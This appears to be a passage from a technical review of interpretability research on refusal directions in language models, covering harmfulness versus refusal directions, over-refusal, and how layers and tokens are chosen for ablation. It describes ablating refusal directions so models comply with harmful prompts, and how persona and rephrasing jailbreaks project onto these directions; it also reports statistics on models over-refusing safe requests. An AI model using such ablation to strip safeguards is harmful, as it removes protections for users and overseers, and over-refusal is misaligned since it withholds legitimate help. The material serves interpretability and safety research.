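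At each token position, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes refused harmful prompts as one cluster and answered harmless prompts as another. It then checks which cluster is closer to two unusual kinds of prompt, harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, both kinds lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last post-instruction token, they lay closer to the cluster that matched what the model did. The blog version also covers neighbouring positions, and only the last instruction token grouped both kinds by harmfulness in every model.

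Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless prompts made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions do different things.

Zhao and colleagues devised a reply inversion task. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, where the model starts from "Certainly", either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

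The harmful request is a better test than the cake request, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and the one that sounds most like a refusal. A push towards refusing words would leave that answer in place whatever happened to the model's judgement of harm. For the harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction made requests seem more harmful, it should have strengthened "Certainly" instead. The two directions therefore have different effects, though the refusal direction could still contain some information about harm. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between the two words. The reply was that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

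*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, but a difference alone is not a split. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine between them peaked around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28, so by the definitions above, the directions merge and then split.

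However, Chua and colleagues did not vary harmfulness and behaviour independently. Their two directions come from the same two sets of prompts and differ only in token position, so the late split might reflect position rather than a difference between harmfulness and refusal. A second pair of directions makes this less likely. The team averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's replies and computed a harmfulness direction (harmful replies minus benign ones) and a refusal direction (refusals minus harmful replies). At layer 27, these two were nearly perpendicular even though they came from the same token positions. Each stayed aligned with its counterpart from the prompts. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis.

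Chua and colleagues also projected successful jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, onto the layer-27 directions. Prompts that asked the model to play a persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, which fits the idea that the model represented the requests as harmful but did not refuse them. Prompts that rephrased the request scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal, which is harder to explain because the model still answered them. A high projection on this refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal.

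In some models, the harm and refusal directions may never merge. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which runs each token through only some of its parameters. The cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. The length of the refusal-related change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, though some of this growth may only reflect the growth of the residual stream. If the harm component grows more slowly, an ordinary harmful-minus-harmless vector in this model would turn towards refusal, as in the mixture example, because the refusal component would make up more of the vector while staying nearly perpendicular to the harm component.

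In the same experiment, the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded within about two layers and was gone by the output, whereas adding the harmfulness direction in Zhao and colleagues' models caused refusals. The models and methods differ too much to tell why the results differ.

Harmfulness may not always be the right second axis either. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, which extends the separation to a reasoning model. But refusal clearly depended on harm in only two of the four models the paper compared, and the evidence for GPT-OSS was correlational. A third model was ambiguous, and in the fourth, refusal depended on broader moral content. For a model like the fourth, a table of harmful and harmless prompts would leave some of the mixture unseparated.

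### Refusing what is unknown and what is unsafe

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals where the model cannot know the answer with refusals where answering could cause harm. They used 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional character, which the model cannot know, and that of a resident in the user's building, which it should not give out, with the numbers of a national library and the building's management office as controls. The team kept only sets in which all six of their models refused the first two requests and answered the controls.

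Subtracting the matching control from each type of refusal gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each with extra refusal training, the cosine similarity between the two directions at the same layer rose steadily, peaked between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, and remained high. The peaks ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, peaked at 0.78 and 0.72.

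This is the clearest case of two kinds of refusal merging. The matched controls remove most, but perhaps not all, differences of topic. The instructions for writing the controls favoured public institutions for both kinds of refusal, so part of the shared direction could represent whether the target is obscure or private rather than well known and public.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common axis. This restates the cosine between the two directions and is not a stronger result. They define the common axis as the line halfway between the two directions, so the angle between them determines its cosine with each. A cosine of 0.79 between the directions, for example, gives $\sqrt{(1 + 0.79)/2} = 0.95$. The part of each unit vector at right angles to this axis has a length of 0.32 to 0.39.

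The relation between the two kinds of refusal may be asymmetric, which cosine similarity can't show because it is the same in both directions. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safety-based refusals from their controls, and it also separated knowledge-based refusals from their own controls with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety-based ones. The researchers infer that safety-based refusal relies more on the shared component. However, accuracy also depends on the classifier's threshold, so a badly placed threshold could produce some of this gap even if the direction is good.

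Researchers have described refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then, in the last layers, specifies the grounds. To find the second stage, they took the part of the final-layer knowledge-based direction that the other direction doesn't share, and projected both directions at every layer onto that part. Both projections stayed near zero for most of the network and moved apart sharply near the end.

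The method is biased towards finding a late split in two ways. First, a final-layer reference would miss any component specific to one kind of refusal that is present in the middle layers but points in a different direction there. The researchers tried other reference layers, and the gap was still concentrated in later layers. Second, they did not divide these projections by length, so the growth of the residual stream would widen a late gap even if the angles stayed the same. The same-layer cosine, which is unaffected by length, remained high after its peak. The evidence for a late split between these two kinds of refusal is therefore weak.

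There is better evidence that the difference between the two directions in late layers affects wording. In the refusal-trained Llama model, Son and colleagues converted final-layer directions into scores for output words. The common direction raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". In example replies, adding the part specific to knowledge-based refusal led to more mentions of uncertainty, while adding the part specific to safety-based refusal led to more mentions of harm.

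### Over-refusal and the shared control group

Over-refusal means declining a safe request, such as translating a sentence that mentions a poison. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared it with justified refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed one direction by subtracting the average activation for answered harmless prompts from the average for refused harmful prompts, and a second by subtracting it from the average for refused harmless prompts. The cosine between the two directions levelled off at 0.41 at layer 17, well below 1.

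That would suggest at most a partial merge, but the mixture problem applies here too. In the table of four groups, the over-refusal direction contains only the refusal component, while the harmful-refusal direction contains both refusal and harmfulness. With the example's early weights, the cosine between them is 0.2/1.02 = 0.20, and with the late weights it is 1.5/1.58 = 0.95. The two directions would seem to merge almost completely, although the underlying axes are perpendicular and fixed. Under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.41 means that the harmfulness component is about 2.2 times as long as the refusal component.

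Sharing a control group also raises the cosine between two directions. Suppose the averages of three unrelated groups, A, B and C, lie at the same distance from a common centre in perpendicular directions. The vectors from C to A and from C to B then have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract C's offset from the centre. The effect is smaller if C lies closer to the centre than the others. Maskey and colleagues used one control group for both directions, so their cosine of 0.41 is not strong evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. Son and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls.

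The result also depends on the data. The original set had only 48 over-refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation. Maskey and colleagues later extended it to 12 tasks and 3,725 prompts. On the larger set, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes them fairly distinct, and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, which makes them nearly the same.

Over-refusal also varied more across tasks than harmful refusal did, and took more dimensions to describe. At layer 12 of the Llama model, activations grouped mainly by task, and the over-refused prompts lay inside their task's group rather than near the refused harmful prompts. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction cut harmful refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. These are relative reductions of 69% and 55%, so the direction has a large effect on both, although Maskey and colleagues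 stress that harmful refusals fell further.

### Two categories at three depths

The experiments on unsafe, unknown and over-refused requests mostly compare angles. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared the effects of ablation at different depths in Gemma-2-9B-IT. This model refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt (the hidden instructions from a developer). At layer 20, the two directions that separate these categories from ordinary questions had a cosine of 0.25.

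The two researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features most associated with each category, and removed them. Removing the harmful-content features at layer 20 lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of self-reference questions at 100%. Removing the self-reference features lowered refusal of those questions to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests was still 95%. Removing random features had no such effect.

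They repeated the ablation at layers 9 and 31 of the model's 42. The table gives the change in how far the model complied with prompts of the matching category, which a language model graded from 0 to 5:

| Features removed | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Self-reference | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The effect of the harmful-content features appears somewhere between layers 9 and 20, while the self-reference features have a small, roughly constant effect. Khindkar and Povarova take these different patterns as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one refusal mechanism.

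One result is evidence against the categories becoming more separate with depth, which should shrink the spillover between them. Removing the harmful-content features also raised compliance on self-reference questions, by 0.65 at layer 31 compared with 0.05 at layer 20. The researchers suggest that layer 31 represents the language of refusal more than the category of the request, in which case both categories would share features there. The layer 31 estimate is very uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.35 and each category had at most 20 test prompts. The cosine of 0.25 was measured only at layer 20, and the researchers fitted the directions to 10 prompts per category. So these data show that control changes with depth, but not whether the directions split or merge.

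To test wording directly, Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-minus-ordinary difference vector at layer 20 while the model responded to self-reference questions. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 for random directions. When asked to reveal its guidelines, it talked about not assisting with illegal activities. Adding the self-reference vector to harmful requests changed the vocabulary much less.

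### Eleven categories at one layer

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers many more reasons for refusal. Its 11 sets of prompts include hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 20, the refusal directions typically had pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

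Most of the directions share one pool of benign prompts as their control group. This could produce cosines of around 0.5 even between unrelated categories, so the overlap may be smaller than it seems. Differences between pairs are more informative because the shared pool cannot easily explain them. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for categories such as incomplete or impossible requests.

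Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single shared control over whether the model refuses, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how it refuses. For instance, the direction for humanising questions made the model emphasise that it is not a person, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

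These rates are so near the ceiling that they could hide real differences in strength. There was also an exception in Qwen-7B, where adding the direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on benign ones, compared with 50% on both without any intervention. Apparently, that direction did not control refusal in Qwen.

Ablation distinguished the categories better than addition did. In Gemma, ablating any one category's direction turned at most 14% of refusals across the whole test set into other replies, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 14 to 39% for single directions and 70% for the mixture.

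Geometry explains part of this. If 11 directions of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average. Ablating one direction would remove 25% of the squared length of each of the others, whereas ablating the average would remove 55% from all 11. The low figures for single directions are still surprising, because Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals of harmful requests with one vector, and Joad and colleagues describe safety refusals collapsing when they ablated the safety direction. A test set that mixes safety refusals with other kinds may explain some of the discrepancy.

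All of the cosines come from one layer, so they cannot show whether the directions split or merge across layers. The 11 directions could have been nearly identical at layer 10 and separated afterwards, or started far apart and moved closer together.

### Do many cues merge into one decision?

A natural hypothesis is that early layers detect many separate warning signs, middle layers merge them into one refusal signal, and late layers turn that signal into different wordings. If so, the cosine similarities between the directions for different kinds of refusal should start low, peak in the middle layers and fall again towards the end.

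There is reasonable evidence that directions merge. The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal become more alike through the first half of the network in all six of Son and colleagues' main models. Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions are more consistent across categories of risk than harmfulness directions are, as one would expect if different kinds of evidence fed a common decision. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a classifier could identify the language of a prompt with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. This suggests that surface differences can fade in the middle of a network and return before the output, although language is not a ground for refusal.

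But a rise in cosine from a low starting point is weak evidence of merging by itself. At the final template token, every prompt has the same embedding, so all the difference vectors start at zero and remain short for the first few layers. Sampling noise affects short vectors more, which lowers the measured cosine. Two directions with a constant true cosine of 0.75 could therefore appear to merge. None of the cosine profiles for different kinds of refusal is corrected for this.

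Refusal also does not seem to be settled at a single point in the middle layers. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip layers to save computation, found that harmfulness was readable at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. (An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one.) Yet skipping one later layer could still turn a refusal into compliance. Son and colleagues' own analysis of attention heads also raises doubt about an early commitment. In two of their three refusal-trained models, the heads that contributed most to the common refusal direction were in the last fifth of the network.

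The geometry gives little support to the idea that one refusal direction later spreads into several for different wordings. The harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B do split late, but that split separates recognising harm from refusing, not one wording from another. The cosine similarity between the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal stays high, and the effects of ablating the directions for harmful content and self-reference seem to overlap more at layer 31 than at layer 20. Wording clearly varies with the direction that experimenters add, but they added these directions in the middle of the network, which suggests that some information about style is already present there.

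One could test both halves of the hypothesis by computing Joad and colleagues' 11 directions at every layer, with separate controls for each category and a split-half estimate of noise. If the hypothesis is right, the average cosine similarity between the categories' directions should rise and then fall across the layers by more than the estimated noise. The late fall should be largest between categories whose refusals differ most in wording.

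## How researchers choose the layer and the token position

A chat model with 80 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 400 difference-in-means vectors, one for each combination of layer and token. Most experiments use only one of them as the refusal direction, so researchers need a way to choose it.

The layer where refusal is easiest to detect may not be the one whose vector does most to change the model's behaviour. In the replication on Llama-3.2-1B, for example, harmful and safe prompts lay further apart at layer 15 than at layer 9, but the layer-9 vector had the larger effect on refusal. Researchers also choose separately where to intervene. Arditi and colleagues extracted their vector for Llama-3 8B at layer 12 and ablated it at all 32 layers.

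### Scoring every candidate

Arditi and colleagues chose by causal effect. Generating and grading full replies for hundreds of candidates would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. Each model opens most of its refusals in the same way, which means that the probabilities for the first token of the reply already indicate whether a refusal is coming. For most of the models they tracked only the token "I", as in "I cannot". For the Qwen models they added "As", as in "As an AI". If $P$ is the total probability of these tokens, then

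$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The metric is 0 when $P$ is 0.5, about 4.6 when $P$ is 0.99 and about −4.6 when $P$ is 0.01. Arditi and colleagues used it in two of the three scores that they gave each candidate:

- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful validation prompts while the candidate is ablated. A low score means that the model has stopped refusing.
- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless validation prompts after adding the candidate. A high score means that the model has started refusing.
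- The KL score measures side effects. It is the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts with and without ablation.

They considered only candidates from the first 80% of the layers that had an induce score above 0 and a KL score below 0.1, and selected the one with the lowest bypass score. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

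Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the network because activations there are close to the output matrix. A vector from one of these layers might do little more than raise the score of "I" as the first word of a refusal. Ablating it would stop the model from writing that word, and the bypass score would look excellent even if the model's treatment of harmful requests had not changed. The researchers wanted a higher-level feature than the first word of a refusal.

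*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this problem, though in replies where Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer because it does not know, rather than in safety refusals. Of the classifiers trained to separate these replies from wrong answers, the one that beat its baseline by the most used layer 28, at the very end of the network. The researchers converted the classifier's direction into scores for output tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and the next was "there", the second most common opening for these replies. So refusal was easiest to read at a layer where the model had largely settled on its opening word. The difference-in-means vector from the same data pointed in a different direction and contained more information about topic, so late difference-in-means vectors may have this problem to a lesser degree.

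### The layers and tokens that came out

The procedure selected these vectors for the 13 models. Layers are numbered from 0, and position −1 is the last token before the reply:

| Model | Layer | Depth | Position | Induce score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | −1 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | −1 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | −1 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
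| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | −1 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | −5 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | −1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | −2 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | −1 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | −1 | 5.9 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | −1 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | −1 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | −5 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
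| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | −5 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The median selected depth is 56%, which is the basis for the common but loose rule of thumb that refusal directions come from the middle of a network. Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B both have 80 layers, but their refusal directions come from layers 21 and 62, respectively. Even within the Llama-2 family, the selected depth ranges from 26% to 65%.

Nine of the models use the last token, which is a line break in the Qwen, Yi and Gemma templates and the last part of the marker that closes the instruction in Llama-2. Yi 6B and the two Llama-3 models use position −5, the marker that ends the user's turn, immediately after the request. Gemma 2B uses position −2, the word "model", which labels the next turn as the model's.

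The meanings of the template tokens give no reason to choose one over another, but the model has done more processing by the time it reaches the later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request reflect harmfulness and those at the end of the template reflect behaviour, so a vector from position −5 may reflect harmfulness more than one from position −1 does. This would affect a comparison between Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B, because their selected vectors come from opposite ends of the template.

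The table also shows how much the filters matter. In Llama-3 70B, the selected vector barely passed, with an induce score of 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.53. In Qwen 72B, only one later layer was eligible, and a looser depth limit might have led to a different choice. If Arditi and colleagues had set the KL limit at 0.05 instead of 0.1, eight of the 13 selected vectors would have failed.

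### When almost nothing passes

The filters can leave very few candidates. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran the same procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and five post-instruction tokens. Only one of the 140 combinations of layer and token both induced refusal and had acceptable side effects. They report that candidates in the Qwen 2.5 family usually failed because they had too many side effects.

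When only one candidate passes, calling its layer the best is misleading, because no other passing candidate exists to compare it with. With slightly different validation prompts, a different candidate might have passed, or none. Wollschläger and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for a direction with gradient descent, which lets them fix the layer in advance and penalise side effects during the search.

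The near-total failure in Qwen 2.5 7B does not mean that refusal is confined to one layer of that model. The filters test particular difference-in-means vectors, and a layer can fail because its vector is a poor estimate. For example, the vector may mix refusal with something else the model needs, so that ablating it disturbs harmless replies too much. Other directions at the same layer might control refusal without that damage.

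Three papers identified layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) followed Arditi and colleagues' procedure and selected position −1 at that layer. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure in *COSMIC* but got position −5. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reported layer 11 as the peak layer for this model, compared with layer 16 for Qwen3-8B. The replication in small models found its best vector at layer 9.

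So the selected layer seems fairly stable across datasets, but the position does not. This may be because vectors from different template tokens at the same layer have nearly equal scores, so small changes in the prompts determine which one is selected. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* shows the same pattern across versions of this model. The selected layer was 11 for the base model, a fine-tuned version and the final chat model, but the positions were −4, −2 and −1 respectively.

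When two papers report layers that differ by one, the difference is often only in the numbering. Siu and colleagues point out that the output of layer 14 is the input of layer 15, so two papers can report different layer numbers for the same vector.

### Choosing without reading the output

The refusal metric depends on the first token, so it counts "I can do that!" towards refusal but not "Here's why I cannot help". To use it, researchers also have to know in advance how a model phrases its refusals. Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC (Cosine Similarity Metrics for Inversion of Concepts) to select a direction using only activations.

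COSMIC first compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and keeps the 10% of layers where the two sets of activations are least similar (eight layers in an 80-layer model). It uses these layers to measure how each candidate direction affects the model, not to extract the candidates.

For each candidate, the method then makes two comparisons at the measuring points, both at the position of the first output token. It adds the vector while the model processes harmless prompts and checks whether the average activations now resemble those for ordinary harmful prompts. It also ablates the vector on harmful prompts and checks whether the activations now resemble those for ordinary harmless ones. The score is the sum of the two cosine similarities:

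$$\text{score} = \cos(\bar{a}_{+}, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{a}, \bar{b}_{-}),$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts, the plus sign stands for addition and the minus sign for ablation. The candidate with the highest score wins.

In the toy example from the first section, the harmful average was (4, 3), the harmless average was (1, −1) and the difference between them was (3, 4). Adding that vector to the harmless average gives (4, 3), which has a cosine of 1 with the harmful average. Ablating it from the harmful average leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the harmless average. The two cosines add up to a score of 1.99, while a vector that changed nothing would score 0.28. The perfect match under addition is guaranteed at the layer and token where the vector was computed, because adding the difference to the harmless average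 always gives the harmful average. The comparison becomes informative at later layers, after the model has processed the edited activations.

Siu and colleagues then apply three filters. The KL limit and the exclusion of the last 20% of layers come from the 2024 procedure. The third filter guards against a false positive at the last template token. In Llama-3.1-70B, scores for the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but scores for the last token kept rising in later layers. They think this happens because the last token is next to the first output token, so an edit there can alter late activations without changing whether the model refuses. They therefore discard last-token candidates from layers beyond the typical peak for the other positions.

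They compared COSMIC with the output-based procedure in eight chat models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also tested it with two kinds of edit. The linear edits are the ablation and addition used in the 2024 experiment. The affine edit removes an activation's component along the direction and puts back the average amount for harmless prompts, and Siu and colleagues apply it only at the extraction layer. Each cell gives the selected layer, with the token position in brackets:

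| Model | Output-based, linear | COSMIC, linear | COSMIC, affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 (−5) | 25 (−5) | 32 (−1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 (−5) | 10 (−5) | 14 (−2) |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 (−5) | 11 (−1) | 12 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 (−3) | 49 (−3) | 57 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 (−1) | 15 (−1) | 19 (−4) |
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 0 (−4) | 21 (−2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 (−1) | 23 (−2) | 24 (−2) |
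| Gemma-7B | 14 (−1) | 14 (−4) | 18 (−1) |

One of the two procedures judges directions by output words and the other by internal similarity. With linear edits, they still chose layers at most one apart in all seven models where both found a usable direction, but they chose the same token position in only four of the seven. The effects on behaviour were generally comparable, though COSMIC's were occasionally worse.

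Siu and colleagues also tried a system prompt instructing the model to refuse everything. Output-based selection cannot work in this case because harmful and harmless prompts get the same reply. When the instruction applied only to the validation prompts, COSMIC made the same choice as before in 10 of 12 cases. The results were more erratic when the instruction also applied to the prompts used to compute the vectors. In Qwen2.5-72B, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered after linear ablation fell from 0.88 to 0.17, but in Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.62 to 0.84.

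That rise is surprising. If the model refuses every prompt, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages must reflect the content of the requests, or a judgement about them that the instruction overrides, rather than a difference in behaviour. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B the resulting vector controlled refusal better than the ordinary one. This fits the evidence that a standard refusal direction encodes a good deal of information about harmfulness, at least in this model.

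### The failure in Gemma-2-27B

The output-based procedure found an acceptable direction for every model except Gemma-2-27B. For that model, COSMIC with linear edits returned a direction from layer 0, but ablating it led to no harmful compliance, and adding it made the model refuse only about 2% of harmless prompts.

Siu and colleagues note that this model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are unusually similar, which may make a good direction hard to extract. COSMIC's scoring method suggests a more specific explanation. In their notation, layer 0 means the input to the first layer, where the template tokens still have identical embeddings for every prompt. The harmful and harmless averages should therefore differ only by rounding error there, so the selected vector was probably noise.

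A noise vector can get the highest score if the two sets of activations are already nearly parallel. With a cosine of 0.99 between them, a vector that does nothing scores 1.98 out of 2, and a vector with a real effect could easily score less by disturbing the activations in other ways. The vector that does nothing also passes the KL filter, because it has no side effects. The 2024 procedure would have rejected it for failing to induce refusal, but COSMIC has no equivalent test, so comparing each score with the score for no intervention would be a sensible addition.

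With the affine edit, COSMIC chose layer 21 instead. According to the results table, the model complied with 53% of harmful prompts after ablation and refused 76% of harmless ones after addition. But according to the discussion of limitations, ablation failed in this model with this edit, so it is not clear how well ablation worked.

Low similarity at a layer could reflect differences in topic or vocabulary between the two sets of prompts rather than refusal, which is a reason for caution about the measuring points. Siu and colleagues describe the 10% rule as a heuristic that may not suit every model.

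### Where to look in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, so the decision to refuse may happen there rather than at the template tokens.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this by generating up to five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. A language model then scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the scores for replies to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.212, which fell to 0.108 among replies that shared a chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome is almost fixed once the model has written its reasoning.

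The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each of four models. For the first, they averaged activations over the end-of-prompt tokens and contrasted prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. For the second, they averaged activations over the whole chain of thought and contrasted chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance. They chose a layer for each direction by testing ablation on a small set of prompts, looking for high compliance with few unfinished replies.

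| Model | Layer, prompt / chain | Compliance score on 24 prompts, prompt / chain | Refusals on 487 prompts, before / prompt / chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 / 23 | 0.29 / 0.89 | 38.7% / 10.1% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 / 21 | 0.82 / 0.71 | 29.8% / 4.1% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 / 23 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 60.0% / 8.5% / 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 / 19 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 93.4% / 7.0% / 3.5% |

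On the 24 prompts that all four models refused without intervention, the end-of-prompt direction did better in three of the four models. On the full test set of 487 prompts, the chain-of-thought direction left fewer refusals in all four, though the margins were tiny in two. The only large and consistent difference was in the distilled Llama model, where the chain-of-thought direction was far more effective.

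Unfinished outputs complicate the result for GPT-OSS. When the researchers ablated the end-of-prompt direction, 39.9% of the model's outputs on the 24 prompts never finished, compared with 4.1% for the chain-of-thought direction. Some got stuck in loops or turned into gibberish. The researchers scored unfinished outputs as 0, so the mean of 0.56 implies a mean of about 0.94 for finished outputs. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction therefore had a very strong effect on refusal in this model, but it also did a lot of damage to the model's outputs.

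The two directions generally had low cosine similarity at every layer, which might mean that refusal uses different directions before and during the reasoning. But the directions also come from different contrasts, one between prompts and the other between chains of thought. The contrast between chains can include the same prompt on both sides, which removes much of the difference in topic. Extracting both directions from the same prompts and chains would show how much of the difference between them is due to token position.

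Averaging over a whole chain of thought also blurs the timing. The researchers examined prompts for which the chain clearly determined the outcome. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one prompt, two openings led to mean compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, though they differed in little more than whether they mentioned a person asking the question. Nearly all the tokens in such a chain come after the outcome is settled, so the average mostly describes the model's state from then on. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was settled more gradually.

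### Checking the choice on new prompts

When researchers pick the highest-scoring vector from many candidates, its score exaggerates how good it is. Suppose 100 vectors are equally effective and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 above the true value by luck. Real candidates are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated, which makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

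To avoid overestimating a direction's effect, researchers can measure it again on prompts they didn't use to choose the layer and token position, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* took its prompts for choosing the layer from the test split, so its compliance scores may be somewhat optimistic.

Researchers need fresh prompts just as much when they choose a layer for some other intervention. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied why Qwen3.5-VL-27B sometimes refuses a request that contains a harmful statement but accepts it when the statement becomes a question. They used activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with those from another. If activations from the question stop the model from refusing the statement, those activations contain something that affects refusal.

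Their development data had seven pairs in which the model refused only the statement. They tried replacing activations at layers 51 to 55 of the model's 64, with three choices of token position. Replacing the activations at the punctuation mark never removed a refusal. Replacing those at the final position removed four of the seven refusals at layers 51 to 54 and five at layer 55. Replacing those at all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed all seven at every layer.

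Because the five layers were tied, Xu and colleagues chose layer 52 using a secondary criterion they had fixed in advance. They then tested that layer on 128 new scenes, which contained another seven suitable pairs. Patching the 22 positions again removed all seven refusals, and patching the punctuation mark removed none.

This held-out test confirms that layer 52 works, but not that it is better than its neighbours, since the new data were used only for that layer. Seven successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%, at 95% confidence. The choice of position clearly mattered more here than the choice among these five layers.

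### Is the best layer where refusal happens?

The selection procedure computes a vector's bypass score by ablating that vector at all layers, so the score depends on how well one vector matches whatever the whole network uses. If the procedure selects the layer 12 vector for Llama-3 8B, that vector might score best because the estimate there has unusually little noise, or because it overlaps well with the directions at several other layers. The selection therefore doesn't show that refusal is determined at layer 12.

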